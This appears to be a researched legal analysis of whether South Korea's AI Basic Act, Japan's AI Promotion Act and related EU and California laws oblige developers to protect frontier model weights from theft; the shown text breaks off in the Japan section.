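# Do South Korean, Japanese and UK AI rules require developers to secure frontier model weights?

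## Model weights and how to tell whether a law requires securing them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers produce them using very large amounts of computation and data, and store them in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are the most expensive to train and could do the most damage if misused, so governments as well as companies are now concerned about securing their weights.

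A weight security duty is a legal requirement that a developer protect its model weights against theft or unauthorised access. South Korea has a binding statute, the AI Basic Act. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 and also relies on guidelines. The United Kingdom uses voluntary arrangements between developers and its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A country can have extensive AI policy and still leave weight security entirely to companies, so whether it imposes this duty depends on the wording of specific texts.

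### What a thief gains, and how

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed some thirty security and AI experts to study how attackers could steal weights. It concentrated on weights because they combine all the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. By comparison, RAND estimated that running a copy costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Besides the computing power to run the model, a thief needs only its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

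RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Some are ordinary intrusions through unpatched software or stolen passwords. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. Attackers can also bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own candidate hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Other attacks come through suppliers' equipment, outside code or vendors who hold sensitive information. Still others use physical access, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

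A company with excellent network defences can still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer, or through a second copy left on a less secure server. A cybersecurity rule that covers only intrusion over a network therefore misses a good part of RAND's list.

No remedy can undo the theft of model weights. The developer still has its own files, so it needs nothing returned, and a court order cannot reach copies whose number and location nobody knows. The developer also cannot refuse a thief's requests or close the thief's account, as it can with customers who use the model through its servers. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A rule that applies only after a theft, such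 as a duty to notify the authorities, can help limit the harm but comes too late to protect the weights.

RAND also proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 most professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet attainable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scale for weights and adds a parallel one for research know-how. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were around SL2 to SL3. Developers do not publish their level.

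### Why a government might not leave it to the developer

Developers have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training does not want a competitor to get the result for free. But a stolen frontier model might also help somebody carry out cyberattacks or develop a biological weapon, and most of the victims would be people outside the company. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want, which gives governments a reason to intervene.

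Customers and investors cannot easily correct this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders bear risks they have little ability to scrutinise, while many of the relevant security details are rightly confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell poor weight security from good until something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with access to non-public information, partly because they distrust companies "checking their own homework".

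The argument for a legal duty has gaps. The upper security levels are expensive and reduce productivity, and RAND's experts disagreed about how strictly to limit access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also thought that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, so a private company probably could not meet a duty at that level alone. Detailed rules could also lead a company to work through a prescribed list instead of looking at its particular weaknesses. A government might prefer to share intelligence with developers, or to wait. Developers may still protect their weights without a legal duty, but nobody can compel them to.

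### Five questions to put to a legal text

AI laws and guidelines use overlapping vocabulary, and a document that mentions risk management and cybersecurity can seem to require securing model weights when it does not. Five questions help to tell whether a document contains that requirement.

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** It has to bind the private developer that holds the weights. A law against hacking binds the thief, and a clause that tells a ministry to promote security binds the ministry.
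2. **Are weights, or the model as an asset, within the wording?** The text may name weights, or name the model as the thing to be protected. It may also speak only of risks, systems or data, and then someone has to argue that weights fall under one of those words.
3. **What triggers the duty?** Common triggers are the amount of computation in training, the developer's revenue, an official designation and release on a market. The timing matters too, because a developer may hold valuable weights for months before any release.
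4. **What must the developer do?** A law can require a level of protection, or require the developer to follow a plan of its own making, to publish a description, or to report a theft afterwards. A bare reporting requirement is not a weight security duty, though it may give a developer some incentive to avoid thefts.
5. **What follows from a breach?** The consequence may be a fine, an order, liability in court or nothing at all. A rule without a penalty can still be legally binding. In practice, though, a developer under commercial pressure will treat the two differently.

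Two existing laws address the matter expressly, and they show what a positive answer looks like.

### The European Union: an adequate level of protection

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

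The article requires a private company to protect the model itself. It does not contain the word "weights", but a model without its weights is only an architecture, so a provider that lost the weights could hardly argue that it had protected the model. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, support this reading. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page extends the protection, "if appropriate", across the entire model lifecycle. The recital also mentions model theft as a threat and securing model weights as one way to counter it.

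Article 55 applies to models classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51, as the EU adopted it in 2024, presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of total computation. It is less clear whether Article 55 applies before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a provider might argue that Article 55 doesn't cover a finished but unreleased model. The recital's reference to the entire lifecycle supports the opposite reading.

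The article's only standard is "adequate", and it specifies no security level or list of measures. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail in its safety and security chapter. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the chapter covers physical security and insider risk as well as cyber defence, and the protection it describes is meant to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. This matches RAND's list of attacks fairly well.

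A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, including its requirement for adequate protection, until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available (Springlex, 2024). A provider that declines to sign the code must still comply with the article and show by other means that it does. For breaches, Article 101 as adopted lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

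### California: a published plan that the developer must follow

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in full in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter adjusted in training that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. This definition makes the second question easier to answer than it is in the EU.

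The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties apply even if the company has not released the model. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, the seventh of which is how it uses cybersecurity to stop anyone, inside or outside the company, from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

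SB 53 does not define "unreleased", but the better reading is that the word describes the weights, so that clause covers any weights the developer has not made public. This fits the clause's purpose, because guarding particular copies is pointless once the developer has published the weights. However, the statute elsewhere refers to a model's "release date", and developers commonly offer a model to the public over the internet while keeping its weights secret. A developer could therefore try to argue that the clause stops applying once the model is on sale.

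The clause does not set a level of protection. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. An analysis of an earlier version for the California State Assembly called this a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency. The bill drew on the work of an expert group convened at the governor's request. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a policy of "trust but verify".

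The statute as enacted does more than make developers explain themselves, though. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. If the framework requires two people to approve every access to the weights, and the company lets one person do it, the company has broken the law. The state can therefore enforce commitments whose content the developer chose. The maximum penalty for a single violation is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a developer within the rule. The public may also not see the full commitments, since a developer may redact what it publishes to protect its cybersecurity if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years.

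If a developer has weak security but describes it honestly and follows that description exactly, an EU regulator could still find the protection inadequate. It would be hard to find a violation in California unless the document contained so little that it did not count as a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not reportable under that heading. A separate entry covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion in property damage, but the harm must come from certain kinds of event, such as a cyberattack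 that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The statute excludes loss of equity value from property damage, so the developer's own loss of market value does not count.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it probably does not cover a fresh theft. The deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident". A theft must be one that "results in" harm to qualify, which on the ordinary meaning of the words means that somebody has already been hurt. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally in favour of its purposes, but "results in" leaves them little room to include a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

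SB 53's whistleblower protections define the same term more broadly, to include a weight theft that leads to death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, not what developers must report. The two definitions are easy to confuse. BSA (2026), an association of software companies, quoted the broader one when it compared reporting thresholds in a filing to the South Korean government.

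Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A developer below the revenue threshold that fails to report an incident therefore breaks a binding rule but faces no fine under this statute.

### Express duty, duty by interpretation, no duty

The EU and California provisions both count as express duties because each is a binding text that names the weights or the model as something to protect and requires a private developer to act. Their requirements differ greatly, so a finding of an express duty should always include the answers to the fourth and fifth questions.

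A duty by interpretation arises when a text binds developers but is worded generally, and protecting weights is one plausible part of what it requires. South Korea's Article 32, for example, obliges certain AI businesses to identify, assess and mitigate risks across the life cycle. The argument for including weights usually appeals to the law's purpose, because a company cannot claim to have mitigated a model's risks if anyone can steal the model and remove its safeguards. The argument against is that the legislature would have named security measures if it had wanted to require them. The case for including weights is stronger when a regulator has adopted that interpretation in a binding rule or an authority has enforced it. Without either, it remains a legal argument, though one that gives a cautious developer reason to prepare.

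The remaining result is that a text creates no duty to secure weights, for one of two reasons. It may be a statute that binds developers but cannot reasonably be read to cover weights, or a document that discusses weight security in detail but binds nobody. The difference matters in practice because the second kind of document shows developers what the government expects and may later become the draft of a law.

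Misreading the word "safety" can also lead to the wrong answer. In AI policy, "safety" usually concerns what a model does, such as giving dangerous instructions or acting against its user's wishes, while "security" concerns who can get at the model. Brundage and colleagues list model theft under information security, which they treat as a separate category of risk from misuse and unintended behaviour. The EU legislature also separated the two, giving the mitigation of systemic risks and an adequate level of cybersecurity as distinct aims in the text on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page. A developer could satisfy a rule that covers only safety by testing a model thoroughly and training it to refuse harmful requests, yet leave the weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief could then strip out the safety training. That is a good argument for reading security into a safety duty,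 but a regulator or court would have to accept it.

The other frequent mistake is to treat a published guideline as an obligation. Guidelines, codes and pledges that state expectations without binding legal force are usually called soft law. Official guidance often reads like a statute, and summaries often use the word "requires" for it. ASIS uses that verb for the EU's code, although the code places no obligation on providers that haven't signed it, and the binding requirement is in Article 55. Whether a text is binding depends on where it gets its authority. A legislature can bind developers directly, and it can delegate details to a ministry, whose rule is then binding within the limits of the delegation. BSA relies on this distinction in its Korean filing, where it asks the government to postpone a binding notice under Article 32 and describes the existing guidelines on the same subject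 as non-binding.

Soft law can still acquire legal effect indirectly. A statute may treat compliance with a code as evidence, as in the EU, or make a company's own published promises enforceable, as in California. A contract can make a guideline binding on its parties. Soft law may also bear on customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as binding, although a guideline that a government deliberately left non-binding is weak evidence of a legal obligation. Without a statute, a contract or customary law behind it, soft law creates an expectation but no legal duty.

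## South Korea: the safety duty in the AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Much of the Act is industrial policy, with provisions on training data, data centres, start-ups and skilled workers. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters two days before the Act took effect that more than 80% of its provisions promote the industry.

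Other provisions require companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which the Act defines by fields of use such as health care, energy and hiring. Companies that work with high-impact AI must also manage its risks and keep it under human supervision. Article 32 adds a safety duty for AI trained with exceptionally large amounts of computation, and it is the provision closest to a weight security duty.

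Article 32 is short, and other texts supply the details. An enforcement decree, a presidential decree that implements the statute, sets the computing threshold. Article 32(3) leaves the methods of compliance to a binding ministerial notice. The ministry has also issued a non-binding guideline on the article.

The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA commented on it. Until the ministry adopts it, companies have a statutory duty but only non-binding advice on how to fulfil it. The ministry may have adopted the notice since then, possibly with different wording, so the draft's terms are worth checking before relying on them.

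### What Article 32 requires of a developer

As BSA summarises the article, a business must identify, assess and mitigate risks across the life cycle of its AI. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The ministry's guideline sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Andrew Eichen summarised them in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. To identify risks, a developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential misuse, using research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

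The developer then assesses each risk by factors that include severity, likelihood, frequency and how manageable it is. The assessors must come from several disciplines and work independently of the development, business and marketing teams. They must put their assessment in writing and update it every quarter. To mitigate the risks, the developer ranks them, chooses measures for each one and gets the plan approved, with more serious risks requiring approval at a higher level. It then repeats the assessment to check whether the measures worked.

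Under the guideline, the developer should decide in advance what counts as an incident, watch for early signs, train its staff and put a dedicated team in charge of the response. Eichen's examples are harmful or illegal outputs, unintended exposure of personal or sensitive information, major malfunctions or loss of control, and physical or social harm from outputs.

The developer must file documentation of its risk management and incident response within three months of determining whether its AI meets the conditions for coverage. It must file again within one month if a modification increases the risk or new risks are found. The ministry would therefore see a covered developer's risk documentation even without an incident, and an official could ask why if theft was missing from it. But Eichen's account mentions no standard of protection that the official could use to judge the answer.

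None of these steps mentions weights. The closest entry is "security vulnerabilities", which could refer to a flaw in the systems that store the weights, such as an unpatched server, or to a weakness in the model, such as a prompt that gets it to ignore its safety training. Red-team testing of AI models often looks for weaknesses in the model, so a developer could reasonably read the guideline as covering only those.

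### Which models the duty covers

Article 32 applies only if an AI system meets three conditions. Its training must have used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative computation, the same figure as in California's law and ten times the EU's. It must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must carry a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The law firm Cooley mentions only the computing threshold in its summary, which makes the duty look broader than it is. The ministry listed all three conditions in a statement the day before the Act took effect, according to another ZDNet Korea report (2026).

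It is less clear when the duty begins. BSA paraphrases the technology condition as covering AI that a company has "built and operated" with state-of-the-art technology, and Eichen explains that a developer under the Act is an entity that develops and provides AI. A company that has trained a model but not offered it to anyone might therefore claim that Article 32 does not yet apply. A company that already sells other AI products would have a weaker claim, since it plainly provides AI already. The reference to the whole life cycle supports the opposite view, because a developer cannot manage risks from the training stage if its duty begins at release. If the duty does begin only at release, Article 32 does not protect the weights before then.

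BSA also complains that neither the Act nor the draft notice makes clear whether the duty applies to AI models or AI systems. A system is an application, such as a chatbot or translation service, that combines one or more models with other parts. If the duty applies to models, it is natural to treat the weights as part of what developers must keep safe. If it applies to systems, developers can more easily argue that it concerns how the application behaves towards users. BSA wants the ministry to choose models because the threshold measures training. Its request was not about theft, but granting it would strengthen the case for including weights.

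Under the draft notice, a company counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). It may leave out computation that did not contribute materially to an actual improvement in performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a material contribution. A failed training run would be an obvious candidate for exclusion, but a run from which the developer learned how to train the final model is harder to classify.

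Under the draft, a company that substantially modifies someone else's AI, and so brings it within Article 32, takes on the entire duty. BSA points out that this company may know little about how the original developer trained the model, while the original developer has no duty at all if its own version stayed below the threshold. This would also leave a gap in weight security, because the company that modified the model would have to manage the risks of its own copy, but the original developer could store the original weights on a poorly protected server without breaching Article 32. A thief would still have to repeat the modification, but that may cost far less than training the original.

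#### Why the ministry said that no model was covered

At the January briefing, Kim said that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the conditions. He described the safety duty as preparation for much more powerful AI, not as regulation of current technology. The broadcaster SBS reported that the ministry's survey found about 2,500 AI companies in the country, about 1,800 of them within the Act's scope. However, Article 32 applied to effectively no model on the market.

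Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation developers use, puts some models above 10^26 FLOP. These estimates are consistent with the ministry's statement, because computation is only one of the three conditions. SBS reported that the ministry would consider the threshold together with the AI's design goals and its degree of risk. The technology condition probably excludes few models above the threshold, since a model trained with that much computation will usually be among the most advanced of its time. If the risk condition explains the statement, the ministry thought in January that no existing model threatened wide and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights.

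The difference may also arise because developers often do not publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from what is known about the hardware, the length of training and the model's performance. A ministry can decline to treat such an estimate as proof that a company has crossed a legal threshold. The ministry might also count computation differently because of the exclusion in the draft notice. Neither ZDNet Korea nor SBS reported which condition the ministry thought each of the largest models had failed to meet.

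Developers have reason to be careful about relying on Kim's remark, which he made at a press briefing and which was not a ruling on any particular model. It also cannot cover models released later in 2026. Under the guideline, the three-month filing period runs from the determination of whether the AI meets the conditions, so the question comes up again with each new model. A developer that has publicly warned that its model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks would find it awkward to tell the ministry that the model poses no wide and serious risk.

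The Act's narrow coverage drew criticism before it took effect. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because so little AI would fall under the safety duties. Kim and Omar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the US think tank ITIF, objected to computing thresholds because they thought such process-based reporting duties would add to companies' administrative burden without making them more accountable. Both criticisms have some force for weight security, since the threshold decides which companies must keep a risk file, and a company can keep a thorough file while its servers remain easy to break into.

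### What the draft notice says about risks and incidents

BSA's comments quote or paraphrase the parts of the draft notice that BSA wanted changed. None of those parts mentions weights, leakage of a model, access control or protection against intruders. This is some evidence that the draft has no detailed security requirement, because a binding list of security measures would have directly affected BSA members such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It is not conclusive, since the members may not have objected to measures they already take.

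Article 2 of the draft defines a risk as the possibility of harm to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights anywhere in the AI life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm. The September 2025 draft had a narrower definition. According to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), a summary by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, it covered only technically foreseeable cases in which the use of an AI system might infringe basic rights or endanger public safety. The 2026 definition, as BSA quotes it, refers to the life cycle instead of use and drops the limit to foreseeable cases, so it more easily covers the theft of a model that nobody has yet used.

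The same article defines an AI-related safety incident as a case in which a failure of the AI "or the like" causes a risk to materialise or causes serious harm to public safety. Theft fits this definition badly, because copying a model's weights does not make the AI fail, and it may go on serving customers as before. Even if the thief later uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, the model has worked as the thief wanted. The words "or the like" give the ministry some room to include other causes, but a company could argue that they refer to events similar to a failure.

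The definition of an incident determines which events trigger the three reporting deadlines in Article 8 of the draft. A company must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then describe its first response within 7 days of that initial report and submit a final report on the results within 15 days of it. The final report must cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the follow-up measures, including the removal of remaining risks, and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

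BSA argues that these deadlines are too short and that the draft does not define when a company becomes aware of an incident. The 24 hours could start when the company suspects an incident, when it has good reason to believe one occurred, or when it confirms one. This uncertainty would be serious for a theft, because it can take a long investigation to establish whether an intruder who reached a server also copied the files. BSA wants the period to start at confirmation, and it wants the ministry to restrict incidents to deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage. That restriction would clearly exclude a theft that had not yet caused such harm, whereas the current draft leaves this open to argument.

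Elsewhere in its comments, BSA seems to assume that some security failures are AI safety incidents. It objects to a separate AI reporting procedure because companies' cybersecurity teams already handle many such incidents, especially those involving security vulnerabilities or malicious exploitation. The objection shows that companies expect some overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, but it comes from an industry association and has no authority as an interpretation of the Act.

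### South Korea's separate guidance on AI security

The ministry has dealt with AI security more directly outside Article 32. On 10 December 2025 it published an AI Security Guidance for model developers, service providers and users. According to MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025), the ministry said it wrote the guidance because existing guidance concentrated on the reliability and ethical use of AI outputs and lacked detailed standards for preventing and responding to external cyberthreats.

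Standards against external cyberthreats could well cover an outsider who tries to copy the weights, though MLex's summary does not mention weights. An employee who takes a copy is not an external threat. Because the document is only guidance, a company that ignored it would not break the AI Basic Act unless Article 32 already requires the same measures.

On 7 July 2026, the ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a guide to security red-teaming for AI, which sets out targets for testing across four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). South Korea's National Intelligence Service is also an international partner in *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침* (2024), the Korean version of guidelines on secure AI development from the British and US cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA.

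The South Korean government knows that attackers target AI systems. So far it has responded mainly with advice and testing guides, while the binding provision in the AI Basic Act refers to safety.

### Whether "safety" includes securing the weights

A lawyer arguing that Article 32 does not cover model weights would begin with its heading and its place in the Act. The heading uses the Korean word *anjeonseong*, which the bilingual list of headings under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) translates as "safety". The usual Korean word for security against intruders, *boan*, does not appear in any article heading in the Act. Article 32 is also in a chapter on AI ethics and trustworthiness, next to the transparency duty.

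Korean law, however, can use *anjeonseong*, "safety", for what English speakers would call security, so the word alone does not settle the question. Article 29 of the Personal Information Protection Act uses *anjeonseong hwakbo*, "ensuring safety", for measures against the loss, theft and leakage of personal data, and the heading of Article 32 of the AI Basic Act contains the same phrase. But Article 29 explicitly mentions theft and leakage, while Article 32, as BSA and Eichen describe it, does not.

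Korean specialists have also found the concept unclear, so the uncertainty is not limited to foreign readers who rely on a translation. Yoo, Noh and Cho wrote in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* that AI safety was ambiguous as an object of policy and that people confused it with trustworthiness, ethics, robustness and responsible AI. They asked whether it should cover only technical matters or also companies' responsibilities and ethics. Two of the three worked at South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

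The better argument for reading this duty into the law rests on the law's purpose: a developer has hardly mitigated a model's risks if a thief can take the model and remove its safeguards. A risk plan that covers harmful requests from customers but not theft omits an important way the same harm could occur.

The conditions for coverage strengthen this argument. Article 32 applies only to AI that could have wide and serious effects on people, and such AI is at least as dangerous in a thief's hands as in its developer's. A developer that accepts that its model is covered can hardly claim that theft of the model would pose no relevant risk. It could still argue that theft is unlikely, but it would have to support that claim with an assessment of its own security. The ministry could also cite the guideline's references to misuse and security vulnerabilities.

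But most of the guideline's examples of incidents concern what an AI does in operation, such as producing illegal content or escaping control. "Unintended exposure of personal or sensitive information" comes closer to covering stolen weights, which could be called sensitive information, but in that list the phrase more naturally refers to a system that reveals information about people or organisations. The guideline on high-impact AI is more explicit about security. According to Eichen's summary, developers should take security measures when they collect and manage data, and build defences against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The ministry could evidently write about security where it wanted to, and even there it did not mention theft of the model.

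The ministry's explanation for its AI Security Guidance also suggests that Article 32 does not require developers to protect their model weights from intruders. The ministry published a draft of the Article 32 guideline in September 2025, and three months later it said that existing guidance lacked detailed standards against external cyberthreats. If officials had thought that Article 32 imposed this duty, the guideline would have been a natural place for those standards. However, the ministry was describing Korean guidance in general and did not interpret the Act.

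Article 32 therefore does not expressly require developers to secure model weights. The part of the article on mitigating risks could reasonably be read to imply such a duty. The case is much weaker under the part on incidents, because the draft notice ties incidents to a failure of the AI. The ministry has had little opportunity to test this interpretation through enforcement, since it said in January that no model met the conditions.

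Even if the ministry accepted the argument, the resulting duty would be vague. A developer could list theft as a risk, adopt an ordinary technology company's controls, and conclude that it had reduced the risk sufficiently. As BSA and Eichen describe them, the Korean texts don't indicate which attackers on RAND's scale a developer must be able to stop. The ministry would therefore have to show that the measures were insufficient, with no stated level of security to compare them with.

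### How the ministry can enforce the duty

The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $21,000. Bae, Kim & Lee list three breaches that can lead to it: failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and failing to comply with a corrective order. Cooley also lists refusing an inspection. Neither firm lists poor risk management under Article 32.

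The ministry could therefore fine a developer for weak weight security only if the developer disobeyed an order to correct it. Before giving that order, the ministry would have to accept that Article 32 covers theft and find that the developer had breached it. A company that had exposed its weights for a year but fixed its servers when ordered to would pay no fine, even if a thief had already copied the weights.

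The maximum fine is unlikely to influence a frontier developer. One of the thresholds at which a foreign company must appoint a representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, and the fine is at most 0.003% of that sum. It is also far below the maximum fines in the EU and California. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety, which Cooley mentions, is stronger, because a developer with many paying customers in South Korea would have good reason to avoid a suspension. But suspending the service would not protect the weight files, and it would have no effect on a developer that had not yet released the model in South Korea.

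The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026. During this time it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations, ZDNet Korea reported. It has set up a help desk that gives companies confidential advice. Eichen warns companies not to relax their compliance efforts during the grace period, because the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

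That power is of limited practical use for securing weights. Without an investigation, officials would mostly rely on the developer's filings, and a developer that believed its model was outside Article 32 would file nothing. A theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone would probably not count as an exceptional case, so even a well-publicised theft might not lead to an investigation before the grace period ends.

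### Foreign developers

The Act covers foreign AI that affects users or the market in South Korea, but exempts AI for national security purposes. Article 32 therefore applies to a US developer that sells access to a covered model in Seoul just as it does to a Korean competitor. A duty limited to Korean companies would miss most of the relevant weights, because most frontier developers are outside South Korea.

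Some foreign companies without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US International Trade Administration page for exporters, lists three thresholds for the previous year, any one of which is enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months. The requirement may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for disobeying a suspension or corrective order. According to Cooley, the representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries and for safety reports.

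This gives the ministry somebody to contact, but the weights may be in a data centre in Texas. Korean officials cannot simply inspect that building, so they would depend on documents from the company or help from another government. They could threaten to suspend the company's Korean service if it refused to cooperate, but the threat would matter less to a developer that earned little in the country. A developer that kept its model out of the Korean market might not fall under the Act.

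### The review of the Act

In March 2026, the ministry set up a group of representatives from universities, industry associations and civil society to study improvements to the AI Basic Act. BSA takes part and expects the group to consider whether cumulative computation is still a suitable test, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the binding notice until the group has finished and any amendments are settled. Otherwise, it argued, companies would have to build procedures around requirements that might soon change.

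BSA's list of expected topics does not include weight security, and the government's other recent work on the Act has dealt with other subjects. In May 2026 the ministry proposed changes to the enforcement decree, to take effect on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists the main changes, which cover help for people with poor access to AI, public procurement, subsidies for using AI, venture funding and research institutes. None of these concerns Article 32. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that in September the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with an internal target of January 2027. In the same article the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development and said South Korea was in no position to do so.

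The ministry might not need a new statute to require developers to protect weights. Article 32(3) already allows it to set out how developers must fulfil the safety duty, and the final notice could list protection against theft among the measures for mitigating risk. That would make a disputed interpretation binding on every covered developer. A company could still argue that the National Assembly had delegated rules on safety, not security, and a court would then have to decide what *anjeonseong* means in Article 32.

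## Japan: the AI Promotion Act and its guidelines

Japan's AI Promotion Act has 28 articles and no penalties. Only Article 7 sets out what companies that use AI in their business should do. The cabinet submitted the bill in February 2025, the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed it on 28 May, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to *日本のAI法制* by One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), a network of law firms. A government plan and several guidelines set out more specific expectations, so a search for a duty to secure model weights has to include them too.

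### A law addressed mainly to the government

The Act is what Japanese lawyers call a basic law. It sets out principles and a structure for government policy, while other laws regulate particular conduct. In the official bilingual text of Act No. 53 of 2025, Articles 4 to 8 give responsibilities to the national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. Articles 11 to 17 list measures for the national government to take, including research support, shared computing facilities and education. The government must also adopt an AI Basic Plan. An AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all ministers and chaired by the prime minister, prepares the draft.

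The drafters wanted Japan to develop and use more AI. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they reach the Diet. The Cabinet Office's paper, *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), described Japan as far behind other countries in the number of models developed and in private investment. It also cited a survey of people who did not want to use AI in future or thought they could not. More than half gave concerns such as accuracy, safety, privacy or security as a reason. The drafters therefore treated public trust largely as a condition for wider use.

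The Act recognises AI as important to national security, and Article 3(2) makes it a principle that Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI. The Act does not turn this principle into a duty to guard anything, and a country can keep that ability even if it loses a copy of a model. Article 12 mentions facilities for storing electronic records, but only so that the government can help more researchers and companies use them.

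Article 3(4) warns that improper development or use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The Cabinet Office gave four examples: training a model to help people write malware, training on a site known to carry pirated works, using a synthetic voice for fraud, and an employee typing customer data or trade secrets into an AI service without knowing who will receive them. None of the examples involves someone stealing an AI model.

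### What Article 7 requires of companies

Article 7 covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to otherwise use AI in business. These businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and by local governments.

Businesses must cooperate under Article 7, while research institutes under Article 6 and citizens under Article 8 need only endeavour to do so. The difference is deliberate, since the Cabinet Office called this part of Article 7 a duty to cooperate and justified it by businesses' role in bringing research into everyday use. One Asia Lawyers also regard it as stronger than the duty to endeavour, although they describe the Act's responsibilities as largely declaratory. Article 7 therefore creates a legal obligation, but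 it requires very little until the government adopts a measure that needs a company's cooperation.

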